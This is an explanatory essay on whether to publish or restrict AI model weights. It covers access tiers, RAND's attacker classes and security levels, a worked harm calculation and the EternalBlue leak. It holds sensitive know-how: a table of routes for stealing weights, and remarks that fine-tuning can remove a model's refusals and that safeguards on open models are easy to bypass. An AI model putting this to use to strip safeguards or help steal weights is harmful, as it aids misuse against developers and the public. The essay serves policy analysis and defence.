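# Publishing or restricting AI model weights: which attackers can be kept out

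## Model weights, ways of giving access, and kinds of attacker

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. A company that trains a powerful model can publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them and decide who may use the model and how. OpenAI faced this choice in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it released in stages. The stakes have risen since, because abilities that help a programmer or a biologist can also help someone break into computer systems or make a weapon. Much of the dispute over publishing weights is about which attackers each option keeps out.

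### What weights are and why they are valuable

A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of calculations, and the weights determine the results of those calculations. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications policy, describes them as numerical values the model has learned from numerous examples. During training, software feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly. It repeats this over enormous amounts of data.

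That process is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are now old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

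Inference, which means running a trained model to get an output, is cheap by comparison. RAND estimated in 2024 that it costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models process, and a thousand of them make about 750 words. At that price, the $78 million spent on training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

A file of weights therefore spares whoever holds it the expense of training the model. Rebuilding the model without the file would mean assembling the chips, data and algorithms again. With the file, an attacker needs only hardware for inference and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, and RAND warns that an attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026),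 contrasts stolen weights, which can be used at once, with a stolen training method, which is useful only to a thief with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it.

A model that is cheap to run per word can still be expensive to set up. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of its very large model Kimi K3 in July 2026. It recommended running the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI, as Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch because demand had outrun its computing capacity. An individual may be legally free to download such a model but have no machine to run it on, unless they rent one.

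Anyone who has the weights can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small amount of data to alter its behaviour. NTIA points out that fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and expects the difference to grow.

### From internal use to full release

A developer has several options between keeping a model to itself and releasing everything. In 2023, Irene Solaiman set them out as a gradient, on which each point trades control against openness. Toby Shevlane coined the term "structured access" for letting people use a model through an interface where the developer can enforce rules, monitor users and cut them off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that both approaches leave decisions about access to the developer, and proposes tiers of access that regulators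 would administer instead. The table below broadly follows Solaiman's gradient, and most of its examples come from the classification by Bengio and colleagues.

| Form of access | What people outside the company can do | What the developer still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Everything, unless someone steals the weights | Google's Flamingo |
| Vetted access | Approved users send requests to the provider's machines | Who the users are, what they may do, when access ends | Anthropic's Mythos, spring 2026 |
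| General hosted access | Anyone who signs up sends requests through an app, or from their own software through an API (application programming interface) | Filters, monitoring, account bans, withdrawal of the model | Midjourney v7, Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| Download of the weights, usually under a licence | Anyone with the hardware runs, copies and alters the model | The terms of the licence, which are hard to enforce | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
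| Release with training data and code | The same, and outsiders can also study how the developer made the model | Licence terms, if there are any | BigScience's BLOOM |

Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of its cyber capabilities and offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing (Zhang 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Some providers of general hosted access let customers fine-tune a model through the API as well as query it. The training runs on the provider's machines, and the customer never receives the weights.

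Developers also change how they give access to a model over time. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 before publishing its weights, and in November 2026 it put the weights of its newer flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

A developer can also give the weights to vetted researchers and withhold them from everyone else, as NTIA suggests. This option is hard to classify because it resembles vetted access, but every recipient holds a full copy of the weights. Meta restricted who could have the weights of its LLaMA 1 model, and they leaked onto the internet in March 2023.

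Zhang places the critical boundary on the gradient at the point where weights become public. Before that point, a developer can update its filters, revoke a user's access or shut the model down. Afterwards, none of these measures affects the copies people have downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) objects to sorting models into open and closed at all and proposes tiers of release, each conditional on credible evidence that the developer can mitigate the risks. Tiers are more useful for deciding how widely to share a given model. But whether a model is open or closed largely determines which attackers the developer can still keep out, because all of those measures require the model to run on machines the provider controls.

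An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call these models "open source", wrongly in most cases. An open-source model, in the definition Bengio and colleagues use, also comes with its other essential components, such as source code, training data and documentation, under terms that let people use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. Experts still disagree about exactly which components must be included. Meta's Llama models don't qualify, because Meta publishes code for running them but not for training them, and its licence restricts use. The distinction matters to scientists because, for example, they need to see the training data to learn whether a model took a bias from it. It matters much less to an attacker, who doesn't need the data and will ignore the licence.

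### What a developer gives up by publishing

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) attributes five properties to models with widely available weights: broader access, greater customisability, local use, no way to recall the weights, and no way to monitor their use. Each property brings benefits as well as risks, and takes a particular kind of control away from the developer.

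With broader access, the developer no longer chooses its users. It may write a licence that excludes people by age or purpose, but it has few ways to check who its users are. The remaining barriers are practical, mainly expertise and the price of computing.

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the final say over how the model behaves, because users can customise it. They can fine-tune the model, store its numbers at lower precision so that it fits on smaller machines (quantisation), or remove parameters it can do without (pruning). Small teams use these methods to adapt models to minority languages or medical note-taking, but a user can also train a model to stop refusing requests. Kapoor and colleagues note that a similar problem arises when a provider lets customers fine-tune a closed model, although the provider then decides which methods to offer.

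When a model runs locally, prompts and documents need not leave the user's own computers, which is valuable to a hospital or bank with confidential records. But the developer can't filter requests the way the provider of a hosted service can, because they no longer pass through its machines.

Publication is irreversible because the developer cannot recall the weights. Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think that this deters many casual wrongdoers, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a system in which users send files directly to one another and which its designers built so that no single party could control it. Flaws are also harder to fix for the same reason. A provider can fix a hosted model for all users at once, while the publisher of an open-weight model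 can only offer a new version and hope that people install it.

Finally, the developer cannot see what people do with the model. Kapoor and colleagues qualify this by distinguishing three places where inference can happen: on the user's own hardware, on a general cloud service, and on a platform that specialises in hosting models. The specialised platforms know which models their customers run, so a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with them. NTIA observes that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which makes legal measures such as takedown requests more effective against them. A model on the scale of Kimi K3 therefore leaves more room for oversight than one that fits on a laptop, but the developer depends on the cloud company to carry it out.

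### RAND's five classes of attacker

Keeping the weights private preserves this control only as long as nobody steals them, and how hard they are to steal depends on the thief. For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including people from national security, the information security industry and AI companies, and divided attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions and build on them.

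| Class | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with some professional security knowledge | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access to the target | Individual professional hackers |
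| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; insiders have access but few resources | Well-known criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
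| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states value most |

The figures are rough equivalents, and RAND treats the classes as thresholds on a continuum. The budget ceiling rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. States can also do more than these budgets imply, because each budget covers a single operation, and a state that already has the tools and access pays little extra to reuse them.

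The classes rank operations, not organisations, so one organisation can appear in several. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Whether an AI company faces OC5 therefore depends partly on how badly a government wants its model. Each class includes the capacities of those below it, and RAND pairs each with a security level meant to stop it. OC3 is the most mixed class. RAND groups criminal gangs with a company's own staff there because, it says, defending against either takes a comparable investment. The experts agreed much more about which attacks are feasible for OC1 to OC3 than for OC4 and OC5, so the scale is least certain at the top.

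Other researchers have used the scale for attacks that don't involve weights. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, for example, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply it to ransomware by OC3 groups and to the disruption of infrastructure by OC4 groups. They also point out that attackers can use AI to fill gaps in their skills and reach new kinds of target, and that RAND's definitions, which cover people, expertise, time, money, infrastructure and access, don't account for that help separately. A lone hacker with a capable model may be able to do more than the OC2 entry suggests.

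A class on this scale describes how well an operation could steal weights, not whether it wants to do harm. An intelligence agency at OC5 may want a rival's model for economic advantage and have no interest in starting an epidemic. A person who does want to start one may belong in OC1, with no hope of breaking into an AI company. Google DeepMind used this mismatch in the September 2025 version of its safety framework, which Zhang quotes. It argued that the low- to medium-resourced actors whom a model would help most with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons were unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft at the level of OC3. The version that replaced it, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps measures against theft of the weights separate from measures against misuse of models in service. It also raises the security standard for misuse risks, according to the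 newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

Skill at stealing model weights does not indicate skill at using them to cause harm. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes, including prior knowledge of the field in which they intend to do damage. RAND's classes also take account of expertise, but in hacking, espionage and physical break-ins. A criminal group able to copy a model's weights may have no member who could carry out the laboratory work described in the model's output.

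## The argument that restriction filters attackers and publication does not

RAND's scale ranks attackers by how well they can steal a model. The main security argument for keeping weights private starts from that ranking, and it doesn't need a barrier that holds against everyone. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Attackers differ widely in their ability to get hold of a closed model. The best intelligence agencies may manage to steal the weights, while most criminal groups and nearly all amateurs will fail.
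2. Restriction therefore keeps out most of the weaker attackers, even if it fails against the strongest.
3. Publication removes the barrier for everyone at once. Attackers still need hardware and skill, but this requirement stops many amateurs, some criminal groups and hardly any states.
4. The attackers who gain from publication are mainly smaller states, criminal groups and individuals, because the leading states would probably have had the model anyway.
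5. If these attackers can do serious harm with the model, restriction prevents some of that harm even though the strongest states get through.

Most of the dispute is about the last step, which depends on how much harm each kind of attacker would do.

This reasoning predates current models. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Their answer depends partly on whether attackers would get the knowledge without publication ("counterfactual possession") and whether they could use it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Which attackers fall in this zone depends on what is published. A scientific idea helps skilled groups that had nearly reached it on their own, while weights especially help people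 who can't afford to train a model. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against judging a publication only by its effect on the most capable wrongdoers, because although states may be the hardest to influence, many other actors have less talent and computing power.

### The argument as a sum

A sum makes the argument more precise. For each class of attacker, let *N* be the number of actors, *a* the share that would get the model despite restriction (by theft, misuse of a hosted service or copying), and *u* the share able to run it once it is public. Let *h* be the expected harm per holder, meaning the harm that an average member of the class would do with the model beyond what it would do without it. Then, adding up over all classes:

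Harm added by publication = Σ *N*(*u* − *a*)*h*

The formula assumes that anyone who gets the model despite restriction can also use it, so *a* is never larger than *u*. The numbers in the next table are invented to show how the sum behaves.

| Attacker class | *N* | *a* | *u* | Holders under restriction | Holders after publication | New holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading states | 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.3 |
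| Other states | 20 | 0.3 | 1 | 6 | 20 | 14 |
| Criminal groups | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 20 | 600 | 580 |
| Individuals | 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 500 | 10,000 | 9,500 |

With these numbers, publication raises the number of holders from about 529 to 10,623. It adds 0.3 holders among the leading states and 9,500 among individuals, although nine in ten of those individuals couldn't run the model even after downloading it.

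A count of holders says little about harm, because an intelligence agency and a teenager each count as one. The verdict depends on *h*. Three sets of invented values, in arbitrary units of harm, show how much:

| Assumption | *h* for leading states, other states, criminal groups, individuals | Harm under restriction | Harm added by publication | Share of the total that restriction prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
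| Every holder does equal harm | 1; 1; 1; 1 | 529 | 10,094 | 95% |
| Harm rises steeply with resources | 100,000; 1,000; 10; 0.1 | 276,250 | 50,750 | 16% |
| States hold back, individuals don't | 0; 0.1; 1; 5 | 2,521 | 48,081 | 95% |

Harm could rise steeply with resources in espionage or sabotage of a power grid, where a state with a large staff can do far more with a model than a lone hacker. The case in which states hold back is closer to a pandemic pathogen, which a government has reason not to release because the disease could spread to its own population and other states could retaliate. An individual bent on mass murder may not care about those risks. Publication adds roughly the same amount of harm in both cases, but restriction prevents only a sixth of the total harm when harm rises with resources, and nearly all of it when states hold back.

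Small changes in the estimates can also have large effects on the result. When harm rises with resources, leading states account for 30,000 of the 50,750 units that publication adds. If their chance of getting the model anyway were 0.99 instead of 0.9, that contribution would fall to 3,000. For individuals, the estimate most open to error is *h*, the product of the chance that a holder attempts an attack, the chance that it succeeds, and the damage if it does. For rare catastrophes, this multiplies very small chances by very large damage, so an error of a factor of ten is easy to make. In the case where states hold back, publication would add about 5,300 units if *h* for individuals were 0.5 instead of 5, and about 476,000 if it were 50.

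The calculation should also include defenders. Here *N* is the number of organisations such as hospitals, security firms and maintainers of widely used software, *a* is the share with adequate access despite restriction, *u* is the share able to use the published model, and *h* becomes the harm each would prevent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 50,000 such organisations, 20% have adequate access to the closed model, and 40% could use a published one. Publication then equips 10,000 more defenders. If each prevents one unit of harm, they offset almost all of the 10,094 units added when every holder does equal harm, but only a fifth of the harm added when states hold back. If hosted and vetted access already reached 35% of defenders, only 2,500 would gain from publication.

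How much a defender can prevent depends on the kind of attack. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a fix exists, how many people would work on it, and what it costs to spread. Software does well on all three because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. Physical locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace master-keyed systems. Nuclear engineering does even worse, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

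AI can imitate people, so many of the weaknesses attackers can exploit with it are social, such as people's trust in a familiar voice on the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applied their factors to the release of models and also tentatively found that publishing models favours attackers more than publishing ordinary software does. Neither conclusion is a measurement, and Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the benefits of openness to science and the economy.

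### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The marginal risk of publication is the harm it adds to what would have happened anyway. Kapoor and colleagues built a six-step method for assessing it. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open-weight models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be right, but can't by itself show that open-weight models increase the danger.

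The baseline affects both *a* and *h* in the sum. An attacker who would have had an equally good model from elsewhere is not a new holder, and one who can do the same damage with a search engine does no extra harm. Kapoor and colleagues examined two cases and reached different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers and defenders already had such tools and it was unclear whether providers of closed models could tell a malicious search from a legitimate one. They made that judgment in February 2024, and it is a poor guide to models with cyber capabilities like those of Mythos.

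For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found a considerable marginal risk. Forgers had long used Photoshop, but it takes skill. Someone can fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict a particular person, and non-experts can then use that version, in some cases on a phone. *u* is therefore high even for individuals. Safeguards on closed image models at least impede this use, but users can easily get around those on open-weight models.

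A release can be compared with the situation before it or, as Kapoor and colleagues also suggest, with a more restricted release of the same model. They warn against assuming that the restricted version is safe, since its safeguards may fail too. Setting *a* to zero for criminals and individuals would make this mistake.

The choice of baseline also creates a problem when several developers publish. If a rival has already released a model of similar ability, *a* is close to *u* for every class of attacker and the sum is close to zero. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, even though all the releases together add a great deal. Shevlane and Dafoe would therefore exclude this excuse and have researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That is the right question for a government or an industry body setting a rule. A single company that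 can't bind its competitors still needs the narrower figure, because it measures what the company's own choice will change.

Kapoor and colleagues don't offer marginal risk as a complete test for release. It doesn't weigh the benefits of publishing against the risks, and it covers only dangers that someone has already thought of.

### If rival states steal the weights anyway

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, also considered restriction weak against states, but he concluded that developers should publish their models. In his letter "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", released with Meta's model Llama 3.1 in July 2024, he argued that America's rivals are good at espionage and that most technology companies are far from able to stop them. In his view, closing models would therefore leave the best ones with a few large companies and hostile states, while startups, universities and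 small firms went without. He answered the worry about smaller attackers by arguing that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep those attackers in check.

The letter found support in Washington. Bailey (2024), in *Open AI Models*, added that if the United States restricted open models near the frontier, other countries might adopt Chinese ones instead. He also cited NTIA's conclusion from the same summer that there was not enough evidence to say either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

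If Zuckerberg is right about theft, *a* is close to 1 for the leading states and publication makes little difference to them. In the worked example, that removes 0.3 of a holder from the total and leaves the other 10,094. The claim about theft therefore can't support the argument without the claim that stronger institutions can check small attackers, which means that *h* is low for criminals and individuals when those institutions have the same model.

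This is plausible for attacks where defence improves with computing power. A software company, for example, can have many copies of a model search its code for flaws before a criminal gang finds them. It is much less plausible where an attack costs little and the defence is slow, as with a new virus that has no vaccine. The argument also has a gap, because large institutions can use a powerful model through hosted or vetted access without anyone publishing it. Publication matters more to the startups and universities in Zuckerberg's other argument, and to small defenders whom a provider might overlook.

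A few months before the letter, Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, disputed the idea that open weights particularly help the United States, because anyone can download them and the countries with the weakest models of their own gain most. American controls on chip exports were then limiting the models that Chinese laboratories could train, and a published American model let those laboratories use a model without having the chips to train it. Withers conceded that reliance on American models might also discourage rivals from developing their own. Chinese companies such as Moonshot now publish very large models themselves, so an American developer that withholds a model no longer decides alone what the rest of the world can download.

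Zuckerberg later qualified his position. In a July 2025 piece about superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks), he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). The change doesn't refute the 2024 letter, but it suggests that he did not think its argument held for all models, however capable.

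In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) share Zuckerberg's pessimism about theft by major states, calling security that could withstand a superpower implausible. But they conclude that companies should focus their security on stopping terrorists and insiders, and that releasing a dangerous model to the public could be a far greater threat than its theft by a rival superpower. They propose a red line against open-weight models with the skills of an expert virologist.

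They argue that major powers can deter one another, partly by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Terrorists are much harder to deter, so the aim is to deny them the means of attack, as governments try to do with nuclear material. Their nonproliferation policy combines tracking advanced chips, protecting weights, and building safeguards into AI systems. This view assumes that states will hold back from doing harm but individuals won't. With those values of *h*, restriction loses almost none of its benefit by failing to stop a superpower.

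Critics mainly doubt that this policy can work for long. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that advanced models could make catastrophic attacks easier and that some people would attempt them. But the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly after the first developer reaches it. Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A terrorist needs a model that is good enough for the attack, not the best one available. A government that tried to deny that level of ability permanently would have to watch more people and more machines every year, with less and less success.

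In the sum, *a* rises towards *u* over time for every class. Toner therefore values restriction as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put the delay at a few months at most. They call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. They prefer spending on resilience, which protects people whatever tools an attacker uses. Their examples include helping schools and hospitals find flaws in their systems and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Even so, they accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and Toner favours delaying the spread of new abilities. They disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues mostly about whether denying attackers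 access should be the main defence, and for how long. The answer depends on the open-closed gap, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one.

### Whether a thief would pass the model on

The sum assumes that a theft by one state doesn't change the access of other classes of attacker. But if the thief publishes the weights, *a* rises to *u* for all of them and the restriction ends. Suppose that each of the three leading states in the worked example, acting independently, has a 5% chance of publishing the model if it gets it. The chance that none of them publishes it is (1 − 0.9 × 0.05)³, so restriction keeps about 87% of its expected value. If the chance of publishing were 50%, restriction would keep only about 17%.

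A state that steals a model's weights has good reasons not to publish them. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post by Banerjee, suggests that thieves could strip out the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons development, or use an unreleased model to speed up their own AI research, which Banerjee considers among the more valuable uses. All of these work better in secret. Publishing the model would reveal the theft and harm the state's diplomatic relations, and the developer could prove ownership, for example if it had trained the model to respond to a hidden passphrase. AI companies would also tighten their security, making a second theft harder. Banerjee thinks a thief with an ideological commitment to open models is more likely to publish than a government is.

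A thief might also sell the model to other states, perhaps for more than $100 million. In the worked example, sales to every other state would add at most 14 holders. That is far fewer than the 9,500 individuals who gain from publication, but it would still be serious if holders with more resources do more harm. Banerjee doubts that the market is large when open-weight models are only months behind.

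The post is informal reasoning and cites no cases. The nearest real case involves hacking tools made by the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the agency had kept secret for several years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained EternalBlue and other tools. According to Baldwin's *The 'WannaCry' ransomware is a stark reminder of a broken system*, the group tried to sell them and began publishing them when it found no buyer. EternalBlue became public on 14 April 2017.

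Someone else had probably been secretly using part of the same arsenal. CERT-EU's *Gothic Panda possibly used DoublePulsar a year before the Shadow Brokers leak* (2019) summarises research by the security company Symantec on a Chinese hacking group that may have had at least one of the tools a year or more before the leak. Nobody knows how the group got it. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak* reports that researchers have linked the group to China's Ministry of State Security. This fits the expectation that a state will keep a stolen capability for itself.

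Publication had very different effects. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) found that one of the leaked tools had infected more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries even before the most famous attack, WannaCry, on 12 May. WannaCry spread using EternalBlue, locked people's files for ransom, and infected more than 230,000 computers, according to Virus Bulletin (2018). Fortune (2017) reported that criminals were adapting other leaked tools and selling them on underground forums. In late June, attackers used EternalBlue again in NotPetya, which hit Ukrainian ministries, banks and power companies and spread to other countries.

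The case supports the claim that publication reaches attackers whom theft alone does not. But investigators suspect a North Korean group of WannaCry, and Ukraine blamed Russia for NotPetya, so states may have done the worst damage with the published tool. The 14 "other states" in the example could therefore matter more than one would expect from their number. The Shadow Brokers' failed sale also suggests that thieves who want money may publish what they cannot sell. If stolen weights are hard to sell, as Banerjee expects, a criminal group or a disgruntled employee may be more likely than a state to publish them. That is a reason to protect weights against criminals and employees even when the best intelligence agencies can get in.

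But the comparison fails as a guide to AI models in two ways, which have opposite implications. After the NSA learned of the theft and warned Microsoft, the company patched the flaw behind EternalBlue on 14 March 2017, a month before the leak. WannaCry's victims were largely people and organisations that hadn't installed the patch. A published model has no single flaw to fix, so defenders would have to fix every weakness it can find, in every program that has one, and for some misuse there is nothing to patch. The model may also become more dangerous over time, because its holders can, as Withers notes, fine-tune it on their own data, and a state may have collections of hacking tools that the developer never had.

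On the other hand, EternalBlue was small and ran on ordinary computers. WannaCry, which contained it, was a file of less than four megabytes and spread by itself from one machine to the next. A model as large as Kimi K3 can't spread like that, and because of the hardware it needs, the number of individuals who become able to use it could be far smaller than the number of downloads.

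## Stealing weights: what it takes to stop criminals and what it takes to stop states

In the previous section's sum, *a* is the share of attackers who obtain a model even though its developer restricts it. One way to obtain it is to steal the weights. Estimates of how many attackers in each class could do that rely largely on expert judgment, because companies reveal little about their defences and spies keep their successes secret. The main public attempt to collect that judgment is still RAND's 2024 study, which set out its attacker classes.

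### The routes a thief could take

Sella Nevo and five co-authors listed 38 ways someone could reach a company's weights and sorted them into nine categories. They included a method if they found evidence that it had been used in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched that it had been used in attacks that never became public.

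| Category | Routes | What the attacker does | Agreement among the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Uses flaws in software to take control of the company's machines | High |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Obtains passwords or keys, for example by deceiving an employee | High |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Defeats the system that checks who may log in | High |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finds a badly configured system or a less protected copy | High |
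| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploits machine-learning software, or copies the model through its outputs | Most agreed that the risk was very uncertain |
| Access to protected data or networks | 3 | Reaches machines that are cut off from the internet, taps lines, or picks up signals that equipment gives off | Low |
| Physical access | 7 | Anything from planting a device to an armed break-in | Low |
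| Supply chain | 3 | Goes through a supplier of software, equipment or services | Low |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes or blackmails staff, or gets an agent hired | Low |

One of the AI-specific routes is distillation, which requires no break-in because the attacker trains another model on the first one's answers.

The experts scored each route from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each attacker class. A score roughly represents the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic (SL1) protection. An operation counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if other attacks must follow. The scores show which routes a company has to close against which attackers, but they don't measure the chance of stealing the weights from a well-defended AI company.

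Many attack routes are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

Eight of the 38 routes scored 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. A company needs to close these eight only if it wants to stop intelligence agencies as well as criminals, and RAND suspects that many companies haven't considered them. States can pay for such methods. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and estimates for North Korea, a much poorer country, range from about $400 million to $800 million.

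The scores describe single operations, so repeated attempts raise the risk. If each operation had a 5% chance of success, twenty independent attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success. A gang might look for an easier victim after a few failures, but a state that wants a particular company's model has less reason to give up.

RAND also thinks its scores may be too low. Most intrusions by states and similarly persistent groups go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts said the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scores assume a foreign state working in secret. A company's weights are much harder to protect if its own government is prepared to use force or legal pressure against it.

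### What each security level adds

RAND used the scores to assign defences to security levels. A defence against a given route belongs in the lowest level whose matching attacker class scored above 1 on that route. The researchers then adjusted the assignments in several rounds with the experts. Each level includes all the defences in the levels below it.

| Level | Should stop | Main additions | Independent layers of defence |
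|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Standard commercial security products, restricted access, multifactor login | Not specified |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunists (OC2) | Weights only on servers and encrypted, with a watch on every copy; outside reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Few people with access, interfaces that make copying hard, checks on suppliers | 2 |
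| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states (OC4) | Protection in hardware, limits on the rate of output | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good security practices, applied thoroughly. At SL2 the company trains all its staff in security, but the level isn't designed to stop dishonest employees, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks.

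Stopping criminals takes SL3, much of which involves reducing the number of people and programs that can access the weights. Researchers run and fine-tune the model through software that makes the weights hard to copy. More than one person must approve sensitive actions. The company plants decoys to reveal intruders, searches its premises for hidden devices, and monitors its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. These measures work against outsiders as well as dishonest staff, because a hacker who takes over an employee's account can do no more than the employee could.

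At SL4, a company stops trusting software or general-purpose machines at critical points. Any program might contain a zero-day, a flaw that its maker doesn't yet know about, and an intelligence agency may hold a stock of them. Physical devices therefore have to enforce the most important restrictions. In confidential computing, for example, the chip keeps data protected even while working on it. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for large-scale use. At SL4, the company also tests its employees' integrity and vets its investors.

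SL5 is stricter still. Most of the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, and nobody may enter the room alone. Hardware and software come from the company itself or an extremely reliable supplier, and nobody can recover an encryption key if the company loses it. RAND compares the protection to that required for top-secret intelligence.

The layers matter because RAND assumes that some defences will fail. If an attacker has an even chance of getting through each layer, and the layers are independent, one attempt in 4 gets through two layers, one in 16 gets through four, and one in 256 gets through eight. But if one administrator can switch off all eight, a spy needs to recruit only that person. Strong defences against one kind of attack also don't make up for weak ones against another. Even the best encryption won't keep the weights safe if a less protected copy sits on another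 server.

### Why SL5 conflicts with serving customers

A model that answers questions from the public has to run on machines that people can reach over the internet, directly or through other machines. RAND concluded in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its SL5 benchmark therefore isolates the weights "except for production use", and how to protect the copies in production remains unsolved. RAND said that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

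It suggested that companies develop special hardware modelled on the hardware security module, which banks and others use to store encryption keys and which can use a key but has no function for handing it over. An equivalent for AI would accept questions and return answers, with no way to export the weights. That would protect the copies that serve customers, but engineers would still have to load new models into the device and repair it when it fails. SL5 also puts security ahead of availability, so staff are not allowed to plug in an outside device to diagnose a breakdown, even if customers have to wait longer.

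A developer could avoid the conflict by never selling access to its most valuable model. But it would lose the revenue that pays for training, and its researchers would still need to work with the model every day.

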